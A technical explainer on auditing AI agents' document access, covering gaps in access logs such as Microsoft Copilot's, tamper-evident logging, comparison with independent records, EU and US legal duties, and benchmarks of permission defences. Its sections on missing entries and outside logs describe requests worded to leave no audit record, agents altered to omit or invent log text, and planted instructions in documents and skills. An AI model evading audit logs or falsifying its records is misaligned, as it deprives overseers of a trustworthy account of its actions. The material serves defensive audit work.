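With all the fields in the record, 98.3% of faults were traced to the right step. That share fell to 48.3% without the details of the input and output text, to 65.0% without the fields for authority and server memory, and to 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after a rewrite.

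The records averaged 524 bytes. At that size, a complete log of the contract question, with nine decision records and eight access records, would take up about 9 KB. Writing a record typically took between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds, or 81.6 for compaction. For a run with a thousand transfers, text records take up about half a megabyte, while archiving screenshots in full takes hundreds of megabytes or more.

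Shah and Kathrotia designed both the record and the faults, so the record unsurprisingly contains the fields needed to find those faults. The gap between the formats may be smaller for faults they didn't choose. None of the six fault types reproduces the stale access list from the contract example, where the policy layer correctly applied outdated data. Shah and Kathrotia call for broader tests with live models and production systems.

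## Missing and altered log entries

The log for the contract question has seven access records for eight reads. A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot left similar gaps in real companies' logs. Zack Korman found it on 4 July 2025 while testing software for Pistachio, a company that sells security training and monitoring. He reports in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. A user could also cause the gap deliberately by wording a request a certain way. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to go through files without leaving the usual evidence. The gap also appeared by chance, so a company's log could be incomplete even if nobody there knew about the fault.

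Microsoft told Korman on 2 August that it would release a full fix on 17 August, and Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* reports that it did. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical" and didn't give it a CVE number, which would have listed it in a public catalogue of security flaws. Korman says Microsoft first explained that it assigns these numbers when customers have to take action, and this fix would reach them automatically. It later gave the rating as the reason. On 14 August, it told him that it had no plans to inform customers.

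An automatic fix prevents new gaps but doesn't fill old ones, so a company that relies on an older log in an investigation still needs to know about any gaps in it. The gaps may date back to August 2024 or earlier, since Michael Bargury drew attention to the fault at a security conference that month, according to heise online's *AI assistant* (2025).

Korman found the log empty, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports that Copilot still produced an audit event, which lacked the file's name. In either case, a search for everyone who had opened a particular file would miss the read made through Copilot. When the site tested Copilot after the fix, the audit record listed the files.

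Logs may lack entries for events that the vendor says are logged. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to generate some of the entries that Microsoft documents for changes to an agent's settings.

### Where entries go missing

An assistant can obtain a document's content in several ways that leave no entry for the document in the access log:

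| Route or cause | Why there is no entry | Where evidence may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cached answer | No search takes place for the new question | Entries for the earlier answer |
| Memory from an earlier session | The assistant reads its own notes instead of the document | Entries from that session |
| Second agent | It uses a different log or doesn't pass on the answer's identifier | The data store's log |
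| Shell command | The gateway records only calls to the file tool | The operating system's record of opened files |
| Full log buffer | The software drops entries so that the assistant can continue | The data store's log |
| Log written by the assistant's own software | A bug or an attacker suppresses the entry | A record that other software writes |

When a recording system's local buffer fills up, either the agent has to stop or some evidence is lost. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent continue and drops or summarizes events under a stated rule. In tests, the system captured every expected model call and every expected call to a Model Context Protocol tool. Its overall completeness over ten scenarios was only 0.652, because it didn't yet capture some other kinds of event. For payroll files, a company might instead want the store to return nothing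 until it has saved the log entry.

Entries can also disappear when several programs write to one log at the same time. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured losses of 9.66% with two programs writing at once, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. No error message appeared, and the software that read the log silently skipped damaged lines, so somebody had to count them separately to discover the problem. If each entry had an independent 9.66% chance of loss, a log of eight reads would be complete 44% of the time. The losses stopped when Jing made the programs take turns and forced each entry onto the disk before continuing.

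Software that writes its own log can omit events by design. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) found such gaps in an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time, so when the model sent several in one reply, it refused them and asked for a single call. It logged neither the reply nor the refusal. For this or one other reason, model replies were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model. SWE-agent hadn't run the refused calls, so these gaps didn't hide any reads, but they did hide what the model had tried to do, which would matter if it had tried to open a payroll file.

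### Protecting entries against changes

In an ordinary log file, an administrator could hide the assistant's unpermitted read of the price list by deleting the fifth of the seven access records. Four techniques that build on each other make this harder.

A *hash chain* links each entry to the one before it. If eᵢ is entry i, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the software stores

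hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

with each entry. If the administrator changes entry 5, the stored h₅ no longer matches it. He can replace h₅, but then h₆ is wrong, and so on to the end of the log. The chain stops a careless change, but hash functions are public, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every value. He can also cut entries off the end, because the shorter chain is still valid.

A *digital signature* prevents anyone without the secret key from recomputing the hash chain undetected. The logging software signs the hashes with this key, and an auditor checks the signatures with the matching public key. The protection therefore depends on who holds the secret key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that in NovaFabric the key holder can sign a false record and no later check will detect it.

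A *Merkle tree* condenses a batch of entries into one hash, called the root. The software hashes each entry, joins the results in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a system that duplicates the last hash when the number of entries isn't a power of two. The seven access records would therefore produce eight starting hashes, m₁ to m₈. To show that entry 5 belongs to the batch, the company gives the auditor the entry and three other hashes: m₆, the combined hash of m₇ and m₈, and the combined hash of m₁ to m₄. The auditor computes

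root = H(m₁₋₄ ‖ H(H(m₅ ‖ m₆) ‖ m₇₋₈))

and compares the result with the root. A batch of a million entries would require only 20 such hashes. The auditor doesn't have to see the other entries, which may concern other employees.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the root that somebody outside the company holds. This could be an auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. In the Agent Flight Recorder, each checkpoint Rₜ combines the root Mₜ of the current batch with the previous checkpoint:

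Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

If the administrator now rewrites the log, even with the secret key, the new root won't match the checkpoint. A missing batch also breaks the link between checkpoints. The company could still try to show two auditors different versions of the log, each valid on its own. To prevent this, NovaFabric has independent witnesses sign each checkpoint.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often each layer of protection exposed the change.

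| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. The detection rates apply only to an attacker who does not change the other hashes. An attacker who controls the machine can rewrite every entry since the last checkpoint, and none of the techniques here can ensure that entries written after the takeover are trustworthy.

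### What the protection costs

Protecting a log entry usually takes little time. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the Agent Flight Recorder on one computer with mostly artificial events. Writing a protected entry typically took 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and the entry was 512 bytes instead of 272. Roughly one entry in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because the software then had to complete a batch and sign a checkpoint.

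The cost of checkpoints on a blockchain depends on how often the company makes them. The table compares the main Ethereum network with a cheaper network built on top of it. The times assume one log entry per second.

| Entries per batch | Time between checkpoints | Cost per 100,000 entries, main network | Cost per 100,000 entries, cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
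| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

An attacker may have until the next checkpoint to rewrite recent entries unnoticed. A company whose assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and logs 17 entries for each would write 170,000 entries, or 87 MB, a day. With batches of 100 on the cheaper network, it would pay about $3.90 a day. These prices depend on assumed network fees and exchange rates, which change.

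Many companies don't need a blockchain. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient if it is kept on storage that prevents overwriting. A timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if the company and its auditor agree on it in advance. A public blockchain is useful mainly when two organizations are in dispute and never agreed on whose records to trust.

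Collecting log entries centrally can be slower than writing them. In a test with 314 machines in ten regions, NovaFabric's server accepted at most 61.6 upload requests per second and lost none, but the slowest 1% took at least 26.8 seconds. An assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day and uploads one record per answer would average about one upload every nine seconds, far below that limit. NovaFabric uploads records separately from the agent's work, so the user doesn't have to wait.

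Jing's remedy for lost entries made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Jing also found that searches slow down as a log grows. Finding a recent entry among 50,000 took 164 milliseconds, and 0.83 milliseconds after Jing changed the software to search from the end of the file.

### Why an intact log can be incomplete

All these techniques protect only entries that exist. If the software never wrote an entry for the eighth document, the other seven entries still form a valid chain with valid signatures and a root that matches the checkpoint. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal for this reason.

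Zhao proves that no improvement to the cryptography can close this gap. The proof assumes that a company and its agent write their own log and may leave events out of it. For the contract question, it works as follows:

1. In one possible world, the assistant reads seven documents and its software writes seven entries. The log is complete.
2. In another, the assistant reads the same seven documents and one more, but its software writes no entry for the eighth. The log is incomplete.
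3. The seven entries are the same in both worlds, so their hashes, signatures and checkpoints can be the same too.
4. An auditor who has only this material must reach the same conclusion in both worlds. If she concludes that the log is complete, she is wrong in the second world. If she concludes that it is incomplete, she is wrong in the first.

In symbols, let x(w) be everything the auditor can examine in world w, and let f be her rule for reaching a conclusion. Then

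x(w₁) = x(w₂) implies f(x(w₁)) = f(x(w₂)).

A reliable rule therefore has to treat the absence of an entry as inconclusive, even if the entries are numbered. The software assigns a number only when it writes an entry, so a gap in the numbers can reveal a deleted entry but not an access that was never logged.

A log with missing entries can still prove that something happened. For example, a genuine entry for the price list shows that the assistant read it. Zhao uses this asymmetry to define three verdicts on a claim about an agent. A later section applies these verdicts to answers and their sources.

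Zhao assumes that a company's software may omit events but never invents them. In the experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues tested both omissions and inventions. They added a hash chain to the record that aider, a coding agent, keeps of its own work, and then made aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. Aider's own hash chain was valid in all 28 runs because aider computed the hashes after it had left out or added the text.

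A separate log, kept outside aider, revealed all 28 falsehoods. Dai and colleagues placed a program between the agent and the model to record every request and reply, and the agent couldn't write to the program's log. The experiment shows that a valid chain can accompany a false record, but it doesn't measure how often agents falsify records, because the researchers chose the falsehoods themselves. It also involved model replies rather than file reads.

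Reading the record more carefully is a poor substitute for an outside log. In a separate test with 115 altered records, one language model identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Twenty people read the records, with three people assigned to each copy. By majority vote, they identified 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

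Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. Three had a log to which software can only add entries, and the other 13 had no such log. Language models made these judgments from the source code, and two models from different companies agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls on special hardware that can prove which software it runs. An auditor could then check that nobody had switched off the logging. This would make the log harder to bypass, but they haven't built such a system, and reads through another route could still go unlogged.

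### Comparing the log with an independent record

An auditor can check whether the access log is complete by comparing it with a record that the agent's software didn't write. In the contract example, the document store sends the data for an access record along with each document. The assistant's software adds whether the text entered the prompt, then saves the finished record in the company's access log. The software can lose or suppress an entry at this step, but the store also keeps its own log of what it sent, which the assistant's software can't change.

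Let L be the reads in the access log and S the reads in the store's log. The comparison goes in both directions:

- S \ L contains reads that the store recorded and the access log lacks. These are omissions.
- L \ S contains entries in the access log without a matching read in the store's log. The software may have invented them, or it may have written them for fetches that failed.

In the example, S has eight reads and L has seven, all of which match. The completeness of the access log, measured against the store's log, is

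|L ∩ S| / |S| = 7/8 = 87.5%.

Every entry in the access log also appears in the store's log (L \ S is empty), so the access log has no false entries. The eight allowed requests in the decision records had already suggested that the access log was missing an entry, but the auditor needs the store's log to confirm that the eighth read took place.

The auditor has to match individual entries rather than compare totals, because a log with seven genuine entries and one false one would have the same total as the store's log. Each entry in the store's log should also match only one entry in the access log. Dai and colleagues found out why when they gave a model the rules of their comparison and had it try to add false text to records. The check caught all the text that the model had newly written, but it missed all 35 false additions that repeated a genuine sentence from the record, because it tested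 only whether the outside log contained that sentence. When they allowed each outside entry to match only once, the check caught all 50 attempts in the next round. For file reads, the auditor can use the call identifier to ensure that each entry matches only once.

Checking the log for one answer doesn't show how complete the whole log is. If software lost 1% of its entries at random, an auditor who checked eight reads would find no gap 92% of the time. The auditor would have to check about 300 reads for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing entry. Software can avoid this problem by routinely comparing all entries.

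Such comparisons can work on new records. In one test, Dai and colleagues fixed their rules before the agents ran, and the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, while the check for omissions flagged 15 of them, all because of the replies that SWE-agent really had dropped. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool result in a run, which the agent recorded but never sent to the model. A company that compares two logs will probably need to spend some time identifying such harmless differences.

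The outside log in *Hearsay* recorded what passed between the agent and the model, which processes started and which files changed, but not which files the agent opened. A document's text would appear in that log only if the software sent it to the model, whereas the document store would record the read either way.

### What no second record can reveal

Comparing the two logs can't reveal a read that both miss. Suppose the assistant also used a shell command to open a copy of an old contract on the employee's laptop. Neither the access log nor the store's log would show this. The true completeness would be 7/9, or about 78%, but the calculation would still give 87.5%. Content from a cache or from memory causes the same problem.

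The second record may also not show who was responsible. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an agent's signed log is intact and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. There are three possible explanations: the agent used a route that its log doesn't cover, an entry went missing, or a human sent the extra email from that account. If the contract assistant works under the employee's account, the eighth read in the store's log could likewise be her own. The figure of 87.5% is correct only if the store can distinguish her reads from the assistant's.

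Two records can agree and both be false if they receive the same false information. Dai and colleagues altered an agent's software so that it changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the agent's record. The log of model traffic therefore also contained the false result. In all 11 runs with a failed result to change, another part of the outside log exposed the change because it had recorded the test program's exit code, which indicated failure. For a document assistant, the store's hash of the contract would expose a similar change if software altered the text on its way to the model.

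Neither record can show why the assistant opened a document, whether the document influenced the answer, or what an employee understood when she approved a request.

Finally, the same company may control both records. An administrator with access to the store's log and the assistant's log can remove the same read from both, and comparing the logs then won't reveal the removal. Checkpoints limit how far back the administrator can do this. A copy held by another company offers more protection. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their outside log exactly. Such a copy can confirm which text reached the model, but only if the provider stores the calls and lets the company retrieve them.

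## Legal duties to keep access records, and limits on them

Whether a company must keep access records depends mainly on what its assistant does and whose data it reads. European AI law requires logs from systems it classes as high-risk, and US health law requires them from systems with patient data. Data protection law limits what a company may keep, because an access log itself contains personal data. For example, the log for the contract question shows what an employee asked, when she asked it, and which files the assistant opened for her.

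### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its logging duties on *high-risk* systems. A system is high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III. It is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people recognize when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must help the provider and the company using the system to monitor it.

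For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list the fields a log must contain. Zhao points out that it also doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about an agent. A recruitment assistant might log every search but not which applications the search returned, and lawyers could disagree about whether that is enough. A guide by the aai-institute describes a draft standard on AI logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, which should provide more detail.

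Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, for example software that compares faces on camera footage with a database of faces. The log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search found a match
- the people who verified the result

Under the second item, the log must identify a knowledge source, but not its version or the entries that the system compared. The third item covers only successful searches. If the police search for a face and find nothing, a log that meets only the minimum requirements shows which database they used but not whose face they were looking for.

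The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that the police must document in the case file each use of such a system on recorded material. In a targeted search for a suspect, the police may request authorization up to 48 hours after using the system. If the judge or other authority refuses, the police must stop using it and delete the personal data linked to that use. Read literally, this includes any face image in the log, so a later investigator might find the time of the search and the database used, but not the image.

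Article 26 also requires *deployers*, the organizations that use a system, to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates for as long as the system's purpose requires, and for at least six months. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* sets the same minimum for *providers*, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name. Other laws, especially data protection law, can set a different period. Both duties cover only logs under the organization's control, so a deployer may have nothing to keep if the vendor holds the logs. They may not cover the document store's own log, because a different system generates it. An auditor might then have no independent record to compare with the access log.

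These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Its stated reason for the delay is that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

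Systems already in use on the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly. One lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer that starts using a recruitment assistant in November 2027 could therefore go years without a logging duty under the Act. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether replacing the language model counts as a significant design change, which matters for agents whose vendors replace it every few months.

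A narrower duty already applies to high-risk and other AI systems. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets companies use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to check AI systems for bias when no other data will do. Companies must strictly control access to this data, document that access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

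### US health data

In the US, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and contractors that handle patient data for them. HIPAA's Security Rule requires audit controls, meaning mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic patient data. It also requires regular reviews of records such as audit logs.

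The rule on audit controls doesn't specify which fields logs must contain or how long to keep them. The Security Rule's six-year retention period covers written policies and any actions or assessments that the Security Rule requires an organization to document. It doesn't expressly mention raw access logs, but many organizations keep them for six years to be safe.

HIPAA's Privacy Rule gives patients the right to request an *accounting of disclosures*, a list of disclosures from the past six years with the date, the recipient, a brief description of the information and usually the purpose of each. The list leaves out uses inside the organization. It also leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and the organization's own operations, which make up most disclosures. If a hospital's AI assistant opens a patient's chart to draft a letter for her doctor, the audit controls should record the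 read, but it won't appear in the accounting.

Patients can request an accounting of disclosures of their health information. In 2009 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to include disclosures made through an electronic health record for treatment, payment and operations. The department's 2011 proposal would also have let patients see who had viewed their electronic records, but the department did not finalize it. In January 2025 the department proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule. A hospital planning its logs should check whether that proposal is now final.

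### Data protection and the right to ask who looked

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, and access logs contain a lot of it, including the name of the employee who made the request. A file path such as "/hr/dismissals/" followed by a surname reveals a dismissal to anyone who reads the log, even if they can't open the file. A search phrase about sick leave can reveal an illness.

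Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR limit what personal data an access log may contain and how long a company may keep it. *Data minimisation* restricts personal data to what is necessary for its purpose. *Storage limitation* bars a company from keeping the data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. Neither principle sets a fixed period, so a company has to state a purpose, such as detecting unpermitted reads, and be able to show why that purpose requires each field and the length of storage. Keeping everything in case it proves useful doesn't meet that standard.

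The GDPR also gives companies reasons to keep access logs. It requires them to have appropriate security and to be able to demonstrate compliance, both of which are difficult without any record of access. The AI Act doesn't displace these rules, since under its amended Article 2(7), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, data protection law continues to apply to personal data that a company processes under the Act.

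A person can also use the log to find out what happened to their data. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in *Pankki S* (case C-579/21) on 22 June 2023. An employee and customer of a Finnish bank learned that colleagues had consulted his customer data in 2013. After losing his job, he asked the bank who had viewed it, when and why. The bank said it had been checking a possible conflict of interest but refused to name the employees.

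The Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to the dates and purposes of such consultations, but generally not to the names of employees who acted on the employer's instructions. The person can get those names only if he needs them to exercise his rights effectively, and the employees' rights must also be taken into account. Article 15 covers consultations inside the organization, which HIPAA's accounting leaves out.

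The judgment concerned human staff, but its reasoning should also cover an assistant's reads, because the GDPR's definition of processing includes retrieving and consulting data by automated means. Suppose the supplier's sales manager asks when the company consulted her data. The access log lists employees and documents, not the people mentioned in the documents, so the company has to find the documents that contain her name and then look up who read them. It can tell her the purpose only if the log recorded the task. If her name was in the document whose read is missing from the log, the company will give her an incomplete answer without knowing it.

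### Which duties cover the contract assistant

An assistant that looks up notice periods isn't used for a purpose listed in Annex III. It isn't a safety component either, because the Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience. The same software can become high-risk if it is used to choose among job applicants or judge whether a person is creditworthy. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from a leasing industry association, gives the creditworthiness example.

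A company that puts a general assistant to a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider, including the logging requirements in Article 12. The original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If the original provider's terms include such a ban, the company could have to work out the logging by itself.

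| Rule | Status | Does it cover the contract assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Adopted, but not applicable until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No, unless the company gives it a high-risk use |
| AI Act, Article 4a | Applies now | Only if the company checks it for bias with sensitive data |
| HIPAA audit controls | Apply now, with a revision proposed in 2025 | Only if a health organization or its contractor gives it patient data |
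| HIPAA accounting of disclosures | Applies now | Only for certain disclosures of patient data outside the organization |
| GDPR | Applies now | Yes, if the company is subject to EU law, since the log names employees |

None of these rules expressly requires an ordinary company to log the assistant's eight reads. A customer contract or industry-specific rules may require it, and a lawsuit can oblige a company to stop deleting logs it already has.

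### Keeping less, and what an investigator loses

A company can keep its access log and reduce the personal data in it, but each method of doing so removes information that a later investigation might need.

With a keyed hash, the log contains a tag in place of an identifier:

t = HMAC(k, identifier),

where HMAC is a standard hash function that takes a secret key k. An auditor who has the key can check whether the assistant read a particular document by computing its tag and searching for it. To list everything the assistant read, she has to compute the tags of all 10,000 documents. That takes a computer well under a second, but it requires a complete list of identifiers. If the company has deleted a document and removed it from the catalogue, the tag matches nothing. She can tell that the assistant read something, but not what.

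Hashing also prevents searches by folder, such as for every read under "/prices/", unless the log has a separate tag for the folder, because the paths of two files in the same folder have unrelated tags. Changing keys every few months limits the damage if one leaks, but then each document has several tags and the auditor needs all the old keys. The tags remain personal data under the GDPR as long as the company has the key.

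Search phrases and prompts are harder to replace, because an investigator may need to read them. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping this text in a separate store that is encrypted or has restricted access, with only a pointer and a hash in the log. The company can then delete the text after, for instance, 30 days and keep the log entries for six months. In the third month, an investigator could still see that a search returned an expired draft of the contract. Without the search phrase, though, she might be unable to tell whether the model worded it badly or the index ranked the results badly.

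An ordinary hash protects a short search phrase no better than a short identifier. To prevent guessing, the software can add a long random number r and record

c = H(r ‖ text)

in the log. When the company deletes both r and the text, c stays in place, so the hash chain remains valid and nobody can test guesses against it. But if an employee later produces what she says is the original text, nobody can check that either.

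Agents that use a browser may leave screenshots. A keyed hash can't replace a stored screenshot, because the page has often changed and the agent's software can't fetch the same screen again. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing only parts of the image, storing only what changed between images, or blacking out personal data before archiving. If somebody crops or blacks out the wrong part by mistake, an investigator can't recover it, and it might include the hidden instruction that misled the agent.

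Restricting who may read the log protects employees from curious managers, but it slows investigations. It can also fail if one of the few permitted readers is the person under suspicion. Dividing the information between two offices reduces that risk. Shah and Kathrotia cite a national identity system for agents in which two public agencies hold separate parts of the link between an agent and its owner, and identifying the owner requires a separate legal order to each. A company could similarly give the log to its security team and the key for the hashes to its data protection officer. It should also record who reads the log and keep the log out of the assistant's search index.

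Deletion schedules lose the most evidence, and storage costs hardly justify them. At the 87 MB a day estimated earlier for a busy assistant, six months of entries take up about 16 GB. The reason to delete logs is privacy, but faults are often discovered late, when the relevant entries may already be gone. The gaps in Copilot's audit log, for example, may have lasted a year or more before Microsoft fixed them. By then, a company that kept its logs for six months could check only the last six months of that period.

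An assistant's saved memories can outlast the log entries that show where they came from. Suppose an assistant summarizes a board paper in January, saves the summary, and uses it to answer a question in September. If the company deletes log entries after six months, the record of the January read is gone by August, and nobody can trace the September answer back to the paper. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the session history behind a memory kept as long as the memory. A company that can't justify keeping the history that long could delete the summary when it deletes the history, although the assistant might then have to read the board paper again.

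## Measuring permission that goes unused

A company can use its access records to investigate what its assistant has read and to reduce what the assistant may read. To reduce that access, the company has to measure how much of the assistant's permission goes unused.

### Two measures

Let P be the permitted set, R the read set and N the needed set. In the contract example,

permitted but not read = |P \ R| = 400 − 7 = 393

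permitted but not needed = |P \ N| = 400 − 2 = 398.

The assistant read eight documents, but only seven count towards the first measure because one was outside the permitted set. By that measure, the assistant left 98.25% of its permission unused. The second measure, excess permission, is 99.5% of the total if the policy permitted both documents that the task needed.

Software can calculate the first measure from the permission data and the access log, but any gaps in the log distort the result. The log in the example lists seven reads, including the unpermitted one, so an auditor would count six permitted reads and arrive at 394.

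The second measure requires someone to decide what the task needed. *SkillScope* uses a removal test, which counts an action as unnecessary if the agent still completes the task without it. Of 68,312 agent skills, 6,590 (9.6%) took at least one action that a task didn't need or that the user's request didn't authorize. One skill was supposed to show a graph of the user's working sessions, but it also included an instruction to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram.

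Both measures treat all documents alike, so 398 surplus staff notices would give the same result as 398 surplus salary files.

### Trimming permissions from logs

Security researchers were measuring unused permissions long before companies used agents. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) traces the practice back to Android phones. In 2011, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues published Stowaway, a tool that compared the permissions an app requested with those its code required. A large fraction of apps requested more than they needed. A year later, a tool called PScout used Android's own code to work out which permission each call requires.

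Cloud services log which permissions people and programs use, so reviewers can compare them with the permissions granted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis of several clouds in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had excess permissions.

A company could trim an assistant's permissions in four steps:

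1. Choose a period, such as 90 days, and list every permission the assistant held during it.
2. Mark each permission that the log shows the assistant using.
3. Remove the unmarked permissions, or require approval for them.
4. Review later refusals and restore any permission that a legitimate task needs.

The length of the period matters because the assistant rarely needs some permissions. If it needs a contract once a year, on a random day, a 90-day log will miss that use about 75% of the time. A longer period reduces this risk but keeps more permissions that nobody needs any more.

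Errors in the log carry over into the new policy. If a read is missing from the log, the company may remove a permission that the assistant uses. If software builds the new policy from the log alone, it could give the assistant permanent access to the price list it should never have read. The new policy will also keep permission for documents the assistant opened but did not need.

More basically, a log records only requests that were made. Suppose a supplier's letter contains a hidden instruction to open the payroll folder. If no earlier question led the assistant to that folder, the log shows no read or refusal for it, so the company can't tell from the log whether the policy layer would allow the request.

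For a document index, the company can solve this problem by recomputing the permitted set. This is harder for tool calls, because they can have a practically unlimited number of arguments. Some defences also use a language model to judge each call when it arrives, so there is no complete list of permissions to compare with the log. Trimming also can't remove a permission that has legitimate uses, such as access to rival suppliers' price lists, even though an attacker could misuse it.

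### Testing calls that the agent never made

Ajar is a program that tests a policy layer directly. Its developers call such a layer a defence. Ajar uses the tasks in AgentDojo, the collection of simulated attacks on which Progent's developers also tested their system. Each task comes with a correct sequence of calls, and a test has three steps:

1. Ajar replays the correct calls up to a certain point without running an agent.
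2. It gives the defence a possible next call. The task may require this call, or the call may use an unnecessary tool, use the right tool with wrong arguments, or do what one of AgentDojo's planted attacks wants.
3. It compares the defence's decision with a label that says whether the task needs the call. A fixed rule assigned this label when Ajar generated the call.

Let d(c) be the defence's decision on call c, w(c) the call's harm weight, C⁻ the set of unneeded calls and C⁺ the set of required ones. The two scores are

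over-privilege leakage = (sum of w(c) over calls in C⁻ with d(c) = allow) / (sum of w(c) over all calls in C⁻)

sufficiency = |{c ∈ C⁺ : d(c) = allow}| / |C⁺|.

A low leakage score is good only if sufficiency is high, because a defence that refuses everything scores 0 on both. One that allows everything scores 1 on both.

The weights depend on whether somebody can undo the call's effect and on who it affects. The examples here are for the contract assistant.

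| Weight | Kind of call | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Required by the task | Open the contract |
| 1 | Reversible read or draft that affects only the user | Open her holiday calendar |
| 3 | Reversible action that affects somebody else | Invite the supplier to a meeting |
| 9 | Irreversible action that affects only the user | Permanently delete her notes |
| 27 | Irreversible action that affects somebody else or money | Send the supplier notice of termination |

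Suppose Ajar tests five unneeded calls with weights 1, 1, 3, 9 and 27, which add up to 41. If the defence allows only the first three, its leakage is

(1 + 1 + 3) / 41 ≈ 0.12.

If it allows only the last one, its leakage is 27/41 ≈ 0.66, although it has allowed fewer calls.

These weights suit an agent that sends messages or payments better than one that only reads. In the paper's example, unneeded reads have a weight of 1, so a defence that let the assistant open a salary file could get the same score as one that let it open a holiday calendar, even though nobody can undo disclosing the salaries.

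### Results for five defences

Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 tests from AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They tested Progent, AC4A and three other defences. Of those three, CaMeL tracks where the values in a call came from, Permission Assistant uses a model to compare each call with the user's request, and Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code uses a model to block destructive or irreversible calls. The table gives the results when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies or judged the calls.

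| Defence | Leakage | Leakage with equal weights | Sufficiency | Attacks the defence would allow | Tasks completed without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 16 of 609 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
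| Claude Code's Auto mode | 0.30 | 0.54 | Not measured | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |

The sufficiency score covers only 92 of the 97 tasks, because AgentDojo counts the other five as complete before the agent does anything. Auto mode has no sufficiency score because Ajar could test only the calls that Claude Code's own agent proposed.

A list of allowed tools that did not check their arguments had a leakage of 0.36 and allowed every required call. A rule written from the correct solutions had a leakage of 0.002 and a sufficiency of 0.91. Permission Assistant and Progent came close to or exceeded that sufficiency, but their leakage was at least 40 times as high. Most of the excess permission they allowed was therefore not needed for the tasks to succeed.

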